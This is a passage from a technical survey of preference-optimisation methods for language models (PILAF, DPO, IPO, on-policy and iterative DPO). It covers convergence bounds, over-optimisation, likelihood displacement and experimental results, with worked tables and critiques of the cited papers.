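The experiments follow the theory only loosely in two other ways. First, the mixture formula gives about 97% guided pairs on Safe-RLHF and 61% on Iterative-Prompt, but the experiments used 70% and 100%. Second, the proof of quadratic convergence relies on the uniform distribution. When π replaces it, each weight also contains the probabilities of the two responses, and the linear term no longer cancels.

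### PILAF and the true objective

Sampling around the current policy has a different justification. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, show that it can make the DPO gradient point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the true regularised objective J. PILAF stands for policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback. Half of its pairs come from π. In the other half, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π · e^r̂ and the other from one proportional to π · e^(−r̂). (In the theoretical version, the split varies by prompt.)

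The argument uses the same cancellation as before. For two independent responses y and y′ from the current policy,

∇J = ½ · E[δ(y, y′) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′))].

Up to sign and a constant, the ordinary DPO gradient has Δ in place of δ. PILAF's weights of 1/σ′ turn Δ back into δ, up to a second-order error. Online DPO then approximates policy-gradient training on the true reward without fitting a separate reward model. But like the plain policy gradient, it makes slow progress on rare responses.

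Shi, Song and colleagues state the result for the objective itself. Up to a positive scale factor, the PILAF loss has the same gradient as

−J(π) + (1/(4β)) · E[ε · δ(y, y′)²], with |ε| ≤ δ_max/(6√3 · σ′(R_max + δ_max)),

where δ_max is the largest pair error and R_max the largest reward. The proof holds ε fixed when taking the gradient. At β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, the extra term can be as large as 2.3 at the start of training, when pair errors may be 1. That is more than the whole range of rewards. Once the errors are below 0.1, the term is at most 0.0013. The approximation is therefore good near the optimum but has no useful guarantee far from it. The bound also grows exponentially with the reward range, and Shi, Song and colleagues warn that training could slow down or diverge when rewards are large or the policy fits them poorly.

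PILAF also has a statistical rationale. Feng and colleagues show that a comparison is most informative when the two responses have similar rewards but would change the model's parameters in very different directions. PILAF draws lopsided pairs more often, which exactly offsets the lower information in each lopsided comparison. As a result, the data are most precise in the directions that affect J most.

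PILAF was tested on Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model both to label pairs and to score the results. The table shows the version that collects new comparisons at every step. In the best-and-worst method, the policy generates eight responses, and the two with the highest and lowest implicit reward are compared.

| Source of the pairs | Reward | KL from reference | Reward − 0.1 · KL |
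|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference policy | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

The paper prints −8.96 for the third method, which does not match that method's reward and KL divergence. PILAF barely improves the reward over ordinary sampling, but its policy stays much closer to the reference policy. It needs the same number of labels and about 1.5 times the computation to generate responses. When the researchers collected data in larger rounds, PILAF matched the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training.

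Developers can also select prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, extend the earlier argument about reward variance to DPO. They bound the DPO gradient for a prompt by a multiple of the cube root of the variance in the policy's implicit win probabilities. This bound cannot hold as stated, because those probabilities are all 50% at the start of training, so their variance is zero and the first gradient would be zero too. Using the variance in the judge's win probabilities instead makes the idea work at that point. In their experiments, they estimated the variance with an external reward model, and training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. The title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which compares active and random selection in online DPO, suggests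 a more sceptical view.

### Biased gradients

The noise in the 14σ theorem averages to zero, but a gradient estimate can also be biased, or wrong on average, like the persistent value errors discussed earlier. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies both problems in reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. The ideal DPO loss uses the total probability of an answer over every possible trace, which takes too much computation. Using one sampled trace gives a noisy gradient. Leaving the trace empty removes that noise but ignores the reasoning, which can bias the gradient. The paper's method, bias-variance optimised preference optimisation (BVPO), takes a weighted average of the two gradients.

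Their analysis adapts a standard bound for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Let f be the ideal loss, with smoothness constant L, initial value f₀ and minimum f*. If the gradient estimate has a bias of at most B and a variance of at most V, then after K steps of size η ≤ 1/L,

average of E‖∇f‖² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(Kη) + B² + ηLV.

The first term vanishes with more steps, and the other two are the floor. They depend on η differently because of how they enter a single step. Smoothness limits the loss after a step with gradient estimate g to

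f − η · ∇f · g + (L/2) · η² · ‖g‖².

Zero-mean noise averages out of the middle term and contributes only to the last one, in proportion to η². Bias changes the middle term, and both that term and the progress from each step are proportional to η. Smaller steps therefore reduce the harm from noise faster than they reduce progress, but they reduce the harm from bias only at the same rate as progress.

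Averaging over a batch of independent samples divides V by the batch size and leaves B unchanged. The table shows the effect of both changes for L = V = 1, f₀ − f* = 1 and B = 0.1, where V is the variance of a single sample.

| Step size | Batch size | Squared bias | Variance term | Floor | Steps to reduce the first term to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2,000 |
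| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 20,000 |

Either reducing the step size a hundredfold or enlarging the batch a hundredfold gives the same floor for the same 20,000 samples. The larger batch takes fewer updates, which helps if the samples can be processed in parallel. Neither change can reduce the floor below the squared bias of 0.01.

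In online DPO with one logit per response, an imperfect sampler does not by itself cause such a bias. If every pair can be selected and the labels are correct, the loss still has its minimum at π_β, and a poor sampler only slows training or adds noise.

Zhu and colleagues choose BVPO's mixing weights to minimise the mean squared error of the gradient, which is squared bias plus variance. This also minimises the floor when ηL = 1. With smaller steps, variance contributes less to the floor, so the best mixture gives more weight to whichever gradient has less bias.

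The BVPO experiments used three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, BVPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, from 18.3% with ordinary DPO to 26.1%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 48.9% to 50.6%. BVPO also trains on a second set of responses, which the model generates without reasoning traces, so the extra data could explain some of the gain. These results do not separate the effect of bias from that of variance.

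## Training too long on a finite dataset

The convergence theorems above describe how fast a method approaches the exact solution for its dataset, but for DPO that solution may not exist. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair of responses, and a large language model can have enough parameters to rank every pair as labelled. The loss then keeps falling as the policy becomes more extreme. Nika and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the length of the parameter vector, which ordinary training does not do.

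### One pair with one label

Let the margin Δ be how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope in Δ is −β · σ(−βΔ). The slope is negative at every finite margin, so each gradient step on the pair increases Δ and moves the loss closer to zero, which it never reaches.

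In the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the better response wins 73% of comparisons. At β = 1, the regularised optimum also picks it 73% of the time. Now suppose that one judge compares the two responses once. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the implicit reward difference u = βΔ grows at the rate σ(−u) in suitable units of time t, which gives

u + e^u − 1 = t.

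The last column of the table averages the regularised gap over the two possible labels, where the correct label occurs 73% of the time.

| Training time | Implicit reward difference | Training loss | Probability of the labelled winner | Average regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 99% | 0.53 |
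| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.57 |

The loss falls throughout, but the regularised gap is smallest near the start. Changing β changes the speed of training but not its end point, which is a policy that always gives the labelled winner, so the KL penalty no longer limits the policy. In this example, the average true reward rises from 0.50 towards 0.73, and the gap grows only because the policy moves further from the reference policy.

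More labels for the same pair would restore a finite minimum. If 73 of 100 judges prefer the first response, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward difference of log(73/27), or 0.99. A few labels are often not enough, because three judges would all agree 41% of the time, and the loss would then still have no finite minimum.

In a linear model, perfect separation is possible whenever the feature differences of the n comparisons are linearly independent, which requires at least n features. The reward model in RLHF minimises the same kind of loss, so its scores can also grow without limit. But the scores are still finite when reward model training stops, and RLHF then optimises the policy against them with a KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO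 removes.

### Whether DPO and RLHF have different optima

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods share an optimum only if the regularised optimum ranks every labelled pair correctly. A poor reference policy can violate this condition. If its log-odds for the better response are −12, the reward difference is 1 and β = 0.1, the regularised optimum raises the log-odds by 10, to −2, and still gives the worse response about seven times as often as the better one. According to Yang and colleagues, RLHF would stop there, while DPO would keep raising the log-odds.

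This does not hold for the population loss, which averages over unlimited comparisons. If the true reward difference is r, the better response wins with probability σ(r), and the expected loss on the pair is

−σ(r) · log σ(u) − σ(−r) · log σ(−u).

Its derivative is σ(u) − σ(r), which is zero only at u = r. The reference policy does not appear in this condition. In the example, DPO's population loss is lowest at log-odds of −2, which is also where RLHF stops. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that DPO recovers the regularised optimum if every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the policy can be any distribution.

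The proof by Yang and colleagues reaches a different answer because it counts only the label on which the better response wins. They shift the regularised optimum slightly towards that response and show that the loss falls. But the shift also lowers this one-sided loss when their condition holds, so the argument would show that DPO and RLHF never agree. Treating each label as certain is what separates the two optima. The comparison is also uneven because it gives RLHF the true reward and DPO a finite set of labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that a restricted policy class can separate the methods even with unlimited data, but that gap is a class error.

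Yang and colleagues found that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term r/β averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. Some of the spread in log-odds probably reflects response length, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response.

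The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin that the policy must exceed. In a test with reference models deliberately trained on rejected responses, CPO reached length-controlled win rates of 24–28% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15–17% for DPO. This is good evidence that a larger margin helps when the reference policy is poor. It fits the ordinary explanation that the KL penalty holds the policy close to a bad starting point.

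### A loss with a finite target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, gives each pair a finite target. It maximises the probability of beating a response from a fixed policy, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. A win probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the reward difference implied by a certain win is infinite. The resulting loss on a labelled pair is

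(Δ − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero at a margin of 5 and rises again at larger margins. In the one-label example at β = 1, IPO picks the labelled winner 62% of the time and has an average regularised gap of 0.094. This matches the best result from stopping DPO early, but the match is this close only because the true reward difference in the example is 1.

IPO also changes what the policy learns when data is plentiful. If the first response wins with probability p, IPO's optimal margin is (2p − 1)/(2β). For a true reward difference of 1, this is 0.23/β, compared with 1/β for DPO. IPO barely distinguishes between large reward differences. Raising the difference from 5 to 10 doubles DPO's margin but increases IPO's by only about 1%.

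A finite margin does not guarantee a correct ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss while ranked in the wrong order. If the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are −8 and β = 0.1, the IPO loss reaches zero at −3, where the rejected response is still 20 times as likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss also does not control the probability of either response on its own.

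### Loss curvature and a summarisation experiment

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) relate the choice of loss to the error of the trained policy. They assume that the policy class contains a policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair, and they use this policy as the benchmark. As in the earlier argument from strong convexity, an excess loss of ε limits the mean squared error in the log-probability differences on the dataset to a multiple of ε/c, where c is the curvature of the loss. They then use a coverage constant to bound the error on the benchmark's own responses, and from this they bound the KL divergence between the trained policy and the benchmark.

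The squared loss has constant curvature, but the logistic loss flattens as the implicit reward difference grows, so the same excess loss allows a larger error.

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise posts and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with those of the initial model. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, quality rose at a similar rate and stayed high. The table shows averages from the last training batch, with the reference policy in the loss.

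| Loss | β | Average margin | Curvature in βΔ | Curvature in Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73 | 0.00066 | 0.0000066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2 | 0.5 |

The last column is the reported curvature multiplied by β², which makes it a function of the margin itself. By that measure, the squared loss is about 76,000 times as curved as the logistic loss, so for the same excess loss the logistic margins can be about 275 times as far off.

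The experiment does not show that curvature alone caused the collapse, because the squared loss also has a finite target. IPO's stability over a long run does not mean that its peak performance is better than DPO's. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.4% for IPO and 25.1% for DPO.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

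During the summarisation runs, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, and they fell sharply with the logistic loss. This is called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss permits it because only the difference between the two implicit rewards matters, as in Song and colleagues' coverage example. Suppose the preferred response goes from 10% to 1% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.01%. The margin rises by 4.6 and the loss falls, while the total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to 99%.

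*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces the effect to the rejected response. Driving its probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, even if the preferred response's probability also falls, as long as it falls much more slowly. The logarithm also makes the loss more sensitive to changes in small probabilities than in large ones.

Displacement requires parameters that affect several responses at once. If each response had its own logit, a gradient step on the pair would always make the preferred response more likely. Suppose instead that the policy is log-linear with one feature, such as length, which is 0 for the rejected response, 1 for the preferred response and 2 for a third response that is not in the data. The reference policy gives the rejected and preferred responses 49.5% each and the third 1%. Raising the feature's weight increases the margin, but it raises the third response's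 logit more than the preferred response's.

| Margin | DPO loss at β = 1 | Rejected | Preferred | Not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 11% | 78% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.9% | 47% | 52% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.03% | 11% | 89% |

If the preferred response has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0, the expected reward rises to 0.78 and then collapses, even though the only label is correct and the loss keeps falling. If the third response were excellent, the same displacement would be an improvement, so whether displacement does harm depends on responses that the data contain no information about.

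### Over-optimisation in language models

Measurements on language models show the same rise and fall in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its labels trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers then optimised policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising while the score from the large model peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the large model's score followed

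d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning, and d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N sampling.

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Under the first formula, the score peaks at log d = a/b − 1. A KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the true score available at a given distance from the start.

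DPO has no separate proxy score to monitor, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports similar curves for DPO and related losses, including IPO, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on summarisation. Quality declined at large KL divergences and often began to decline before the first pass over the data ended, so a model can be overtrained without seeing any comparison twice.

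Responses that are rare in the data are one cause of over-optimisation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) includes a simulation with three possible responses, one of which makes up 93% of the data. The rewards of the other two are hard to estimate, so an optimiser may choose one whose reward is overestimated by chance. A penalty for leaving the reference policy helps if that policy also generated the data. Otherwise, a response can be common under the reference policy but rare in the data, so the penalty for choosing it is small even though its reward estimate is poor.

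### Why training seems to level off

Loss curves in real training runs flatten even though margins can grow without limit. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) models the average margin as a steady upward drift plus random noise. The drift is always positive, so the average has no equilibrium. Training can still appear to plateau because the sigmoid's gradient weakens, random batches add noise, the learning rate decays towards zero, and the run ends. The weakening gradient alone can produce a nearly flat curve, since each tenfold increase in training time in the one-pair example adds only about 2.3 to the implicit reward difference.

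Kruzhilov presents this account as intuition and does not measure how much each cause contributes. The account also simplifies by treating the margin as a single number. When labels conflict, the pulls from different comparisons can cancel at a finite margin, so the lack of an equilibrium is specific to data that the model can separate.

A simpler version of the model makes predictions that Kruzhilov did test. Suppose training effectively stops once the slope of the loss, β · σ(−βΔ), falls to some tolerance τ. Solving for the margin gives

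Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β above 2τ.

When β is below 2τ, the slope is under the tolerance from the start, so the policy should hardly move. The margin should be largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrink for larger β. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of about 36,000 training pairs, for six passes at a fixed peak learning rate. The last column uses τ = 0.00064, which Kruzhilov fitted to the same runs.

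| β | KL per token | Average margin on new pairs | Predicted limit for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The measured margins rise and fall roughly as predicted, though most are about a third of the limit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because τ was fitted to the shape. Still, the runs show that with plain gradient descent, a very small β mainly slows training, contrary to the common belief that a smaller β always lets the policy move further. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as AdamW, hide much of this effect.

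Two further runs on the UltraFeedback dataset show how little one can infer about the policy from the loss. Kruzhilov halved β and doubled the learning rate, keeping their product unchanged.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after three passes | 0.526 | 0.531 |
| Validation loss after six passes | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token after three passes | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| KL per token after six passes | 0.81 | 0.28 |
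| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The final losses are almost identical, but one policy has moved about three times as far in KL divergence, and its win rate is 14 points lower. During the last three passes, the KL divergence rose by 27% in one run and 37% in the other while the loss barely changed, so a developer who watched only the loss would have concluded that training had finished. The win rates were measured at the end of training, so they do not show whether either run had passed its peak. Kruzhilov also proposes dividing the loss by β, which makes such runs easier to tell apart but does not give the loss a minimum on separable data.

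### When stopping early lowers the true error

Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a limit on how far the parameters can move from their starting values. The trade-off is easiest to see for a single parameter whose true value is 1 and whose starting value is 0. Suppose full training would give an estimate that is right on average but has random error with standard deviation s. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss covers a fraction q of the distance to that estimate, and the expected squared error is

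(1 − q)² + q² · s².

The first term is the remaining distance to the true value, and the second is the noise fitted so far. The sum is smallest at q = 1/(1 + s²), which is always below 1. The last column assumes that each step covers 1% of the remaining distance.

| Noise s | Error before training | Error at the best stopping point | Error after full training | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
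| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 69 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

With precise data, stopping early gains almost nothing, and stopping much too early leaves a substantial error. Full training on noisy data can leave the parameter worse than no training at all. Because s² is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, a larger dataset justifies a longer run.

A language model has many such parameters, and the same stopping time applies to all of them. This can still work because gradient descent moves slowly in directions that the data rarely cover, where the estimates are noisiest. Early stopping leaves these directions near the reference policy and keeps most of what the model has learned from common comparisons. It doesn't require estimating which responses are rare. It works less well when a rare response shares parameters with common ones, as in the displacement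 example. The same is true when the labels are systematically wrong, because the error is then in the directions that training learns first.

A policy stopped at a good point can have the negative optimisation error mentioned in the first section. On separable data, DPO has no finite exact solution to compare that policy with, and how far the policy moves depends on the stopping time, the learning rate and β together. The best time to stop cannot be determined from the training loss. In the summarisation experiment, it was at about 2,000 steps, based on fresh judgements of the model's own outputs, and the loss was still falling at that point.

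## Repeating DPO on fresh samples from the current policy

Stopping early limits the damage from a fixed dataset, but it adds no information about the new policy's responses. On-policy DPO collects that information in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates n pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and the developer fits a new policy to these comparisons with the ordinary DPO loss. The reference policy stays the same throughout. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that the error falls geometrically from round to round, down to a floor that depends on n.

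### The error after one round

The analysis assumes Bradley–Terry labels and log-linear policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)),

where φ is a vector of d features with length at most 1, and θ has length at most R. The regularised optimum π_β belongs to this class, with parameters θ*, so there is no class error. The reference policy has θ = 0, which means that R bounds its distance from the target.

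A policy's coverage coefficient C is the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance of the target's responses is at most C times that of the policy's own responses. The target itself has C = 1. Let C(r) be the largest coefficient among all policies within distance r of θ*. C(r) is at most e^(2r) and can be much smaller.

The proof follows the error of one refit through four steps:

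1. DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, so its predicted win probabilities have a mean squared error of order d/n on pairs from the current policy.
2. Converting probabilities into reward differences multiplies the squared error by up to about e^(4βR).
3. A reward difference equals βθ* · Δφ, so dividing by β² gives the squared error in θ · Δφ.
4. Multiplying by C(r_k), where r_k bounds the current distance from θ*, gives the error on the target's responses. Dividing by v_min, the smallest variance of the target's features in any direction, turns this into a distance.

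Leaving out a constant and a logarithm, the new distance satisfies

r_{k+1}² ≤ e^(4βR) · d · C(r_k)/(v_min · β² · n),

provided that this makes r_{k+1} no larger than R or 1/(2β).

### Why coverage improves

The corollaries set β to about 1/R, which keeps the rewards at a moderate size. Without the factors for the features, the bound becomes

r_{k+1}² ≈ R² · C(r_k)/n.

A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and brings the policy closer still. The table applies this formula with R = 10, n = 40,000 and an initial coverage coefficient of 10,000. It assumes that the coefficient grows exponentially with distance r from the target, as C(r) = 10,000^(r/10).

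| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.06 |

More rounds would bring the distance down to about 0.05 and no further, because C cannot fall below 1.

In the general theorem, the developer picks a factor η below 1. If n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R)/η², the squared distance after K rounds is at most the larger of R² · η^(2K) and a floor of order R²/n. The initial coverage affects the threshold but not the floor. The squared distance also bounds the KL divergence from π_β, so in the example, with β = 0.1, the regularised gap is at most about 0.0004 after three rounds.

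This floor is a statistical error, and extra rounds do not lower it because each refit uses only the latest batch. Near the target, all batches are about equally informative, so pooling them should reduce the floor, but the theorem does not cover pooling. The regularisation bias also remains, since neither β nor the reference policy changes.

### Learning only from the initial policy's samples

Kim, Yun and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs drawn from the initial policy. In the worst case, the expected distance between such a method's estimate and θ* is at least of order √(C(R)/n). The proof uses a single prompt and a target that gives all responses similar probabilities, while the initial policy almost never produces some of them. With a coverage coefficient of 10,000, roughly one comparison in 10,000 is informative about those rare responses.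 A million comparisons then contain about 100 informative ones, which is enough for an error of about 1/√100, or 0.1.

For a target error ε, the two requirements are

- offline: C(R)/ε² comparisons
- on-policy: about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with the larger of C(R) and R²/ε² comparisons.

With C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this gives 1,000,000 offline comparisons against about 46,000 over five rounds.

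The second number is too low even under the simplified formula. With a batch of exactly 10,000, the distance after the first round would still be 10. The three rounds in the table use 120,000 comparisons, about an eighth of the offline number. But the offline number is only a lower bound, and applying the one-round formula to samples from the initial policy would give 100 million.

The paper describes the advantage as exponential, which is true of the factor that multiplies C(R). This factor is 1/ε² offline and ln(R/ε) on-policy. The total saving is smaller because on-policy DPO still needs R²/ε² comparisons. For small ε, offline DPO therefore needs about C(R)/R² times as many comparisons as on-policy DPO, or 100 times as many in the example.

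Varying the batch size reduces the total further. Under the same formula, successive batches of about 40,000, 2,500, 600 and 25,000 would reduce the distance from 10 to 5, then to 2, 1 and 0.1, for a total of about 68,000. The first batch has to be large because coverage is poor, and the last because the target precision is high.

A second algorithm removes the dependence on initial coverage. It draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to vary the features in every direction, and two rounds of order dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough. But the design requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and the paper leaves open how to avoid that.

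### Constants, β and inexact refits

The factor e^(4βR) arises because reward differences can be as large as 2βR, and comparisons with large differences have nearly certain outcomes, so they carry little information. The factor is about 55 at βR = 1, 3,000 at βR = 2 and 485 million at βR = 5.

For a given reward function, changing β does not change this factor, because R is proportional to 1/β. Coverage is the greater concern, because halving β doubles R. If coverage worsens exponentially with distance, this raises a coverage coefficient of 10,000 to 100 million. A smaller β therefore reduces regularisation bias but can make the required first batch impractically large.

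The numbers above also leave out d/v_min, which is at least d². With 100 features, the best possible v_min and 95% confidence, the constants in the theorem raise the first batch from 40,000 comparisons to about 43 trillion. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error depends on coverage, but the batch sizes it gives are too large to use in practice.

The theorem also assumes that every refit finds the exact minimiser of the DPO loss. The proof needs less, because it uses only the fact that the fitted policy has a training loss no higher than the target's. If the average loss is instead within τ of its minimum, the same argument adds 2τ to the mean squared error in the win probabilities. Without constants, the one-round formula becomes

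r_{k+1}² ≈ R² · C(r_k) · (1/n + τ).

An inexact refit has the same effect as a smaller batch. In the example, a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a batch of fewer than 1,000 comparisons, which is too few to guarantee any progress in the first round. With batches of 80,000, the tolerance could be about 0.00001. Reaching that tolerance from the initial loss of 0.69 requires halving the excess loss about 16 times.

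The requirement is strict because all of the excess loss might come from responses that the current policy rarely produces but the target often does. Later rounds have better coverage and tolerate more error, but any fixed τ still adds R²τ to the floor. A run that stops early could do better than the bound, since early stopping can reduce the effect of noisy labels.

### Results with language models

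Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with β = 0.05, using the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Ordinary DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over offline data. With gains of 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points, the win rate seems to be approaching a limit, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the gains are shrinking geometrically.

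The second test used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained to summarise posts over five rounds and with five random seeds. On-policy DPO kept a clear lead, while offline DPO levelled off early and declined after its first pass. The offline run reused the pairs from the first round while the on-policy run received new pairs each round, so the comparison mixes the benefit of better coverage with that of more labels. Testing the theorem's prediction would require giving the offline method an equal number of new pairs from the initial policy.

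The researchers also tried replacing each vote with the reward model's estimated win probability. In theory, removing the randomness of the votes makes the error fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a floor set by the reward model's error. In the chat experiment, this version reached 44.0% after three rounds, slightly below on-policy DPO.

### Moving the reference policy as well

Many iterative schemes also replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. This changes the policy that training approaches. With exact refits, every round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalises, so after k rounds

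π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β).

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states that, for training on verifiable rewards, π_k is the regularised optimum for the original reference policy at strength β/k. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, so its effect fades over successive rounds. The policy approaches the reward maximiser among responses with nonzero initial probability.

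The table shows this for the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, β = 1 and a 50/50 starting policy. The last column gives the regularised gap on the original objective.

| Round | Effective β | Probability of the better response | Reward gap | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.28 |
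| 10 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.31 |

With a fixed reference policy, the probability would stay at 73%. Moving the reference removes the regularisation bias, which helps if the reward is right and only the reward matters, but is a drawback if the developer wants varied responses or relies on the penalty to guard against errors in the reward.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, obtain exact formulas for a model with continuous responses. The response is a number y, the best answer is a linear function w* · x of the prompt, and the reward is −(y − w* · x)². The policy is a normal distribution with mean w · x and variance s². If each round finds the exact DPO optimum, then after t rounds

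w_t − w* = β/(β + 2t · s₀²) · (w₀ − w*), and s_t² = β · s₀²/(β + 2t · s₀²).

At β = 2 and an initial variance of 1, the variance and the error in the mean both fall to 1/(t + 1) of their starting values after t rounds. They reach 10% after nine rounds and 1% after 99. With a fixed reference policy, both would stay at half their starting values.

Convergence is slower here than in the two-response example, where each round multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(1/β). As the normal distribution narrows, the responses it produces have nearly equal rewards, so the next reweighting changes little.

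With a fixed reference policy, the error from an approximate refit would remain as a floor, but if the reference moves each round, the policy can keep improving despite that error. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An exact round raises the log-odds of success by 1/β, so a round with any fixed error below 1/β still makes some progress. At β = 0.1, each round could fall 9 units of log-odds short of its target and still gain 1.

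Errors in the labels are more dangerous. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a policy distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next reference, which carries the distortion into the next objective. If the errors are independent, their sum over k rounds grows like √k while the effect of the true reward grows like k, so the errors matter less over time. The effect of a judge's consistent bias also grows like k, so the policy ends up maximising the biased reward.

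REBEL is a moving-reference method that fits the policy's log-probability ratios to differences in a reward model's scores. Kim, Yun and colleagues compared it with a calibrated version, which subtracts part of the implicit reward already learned. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in the same chat setting as before.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
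|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibration | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

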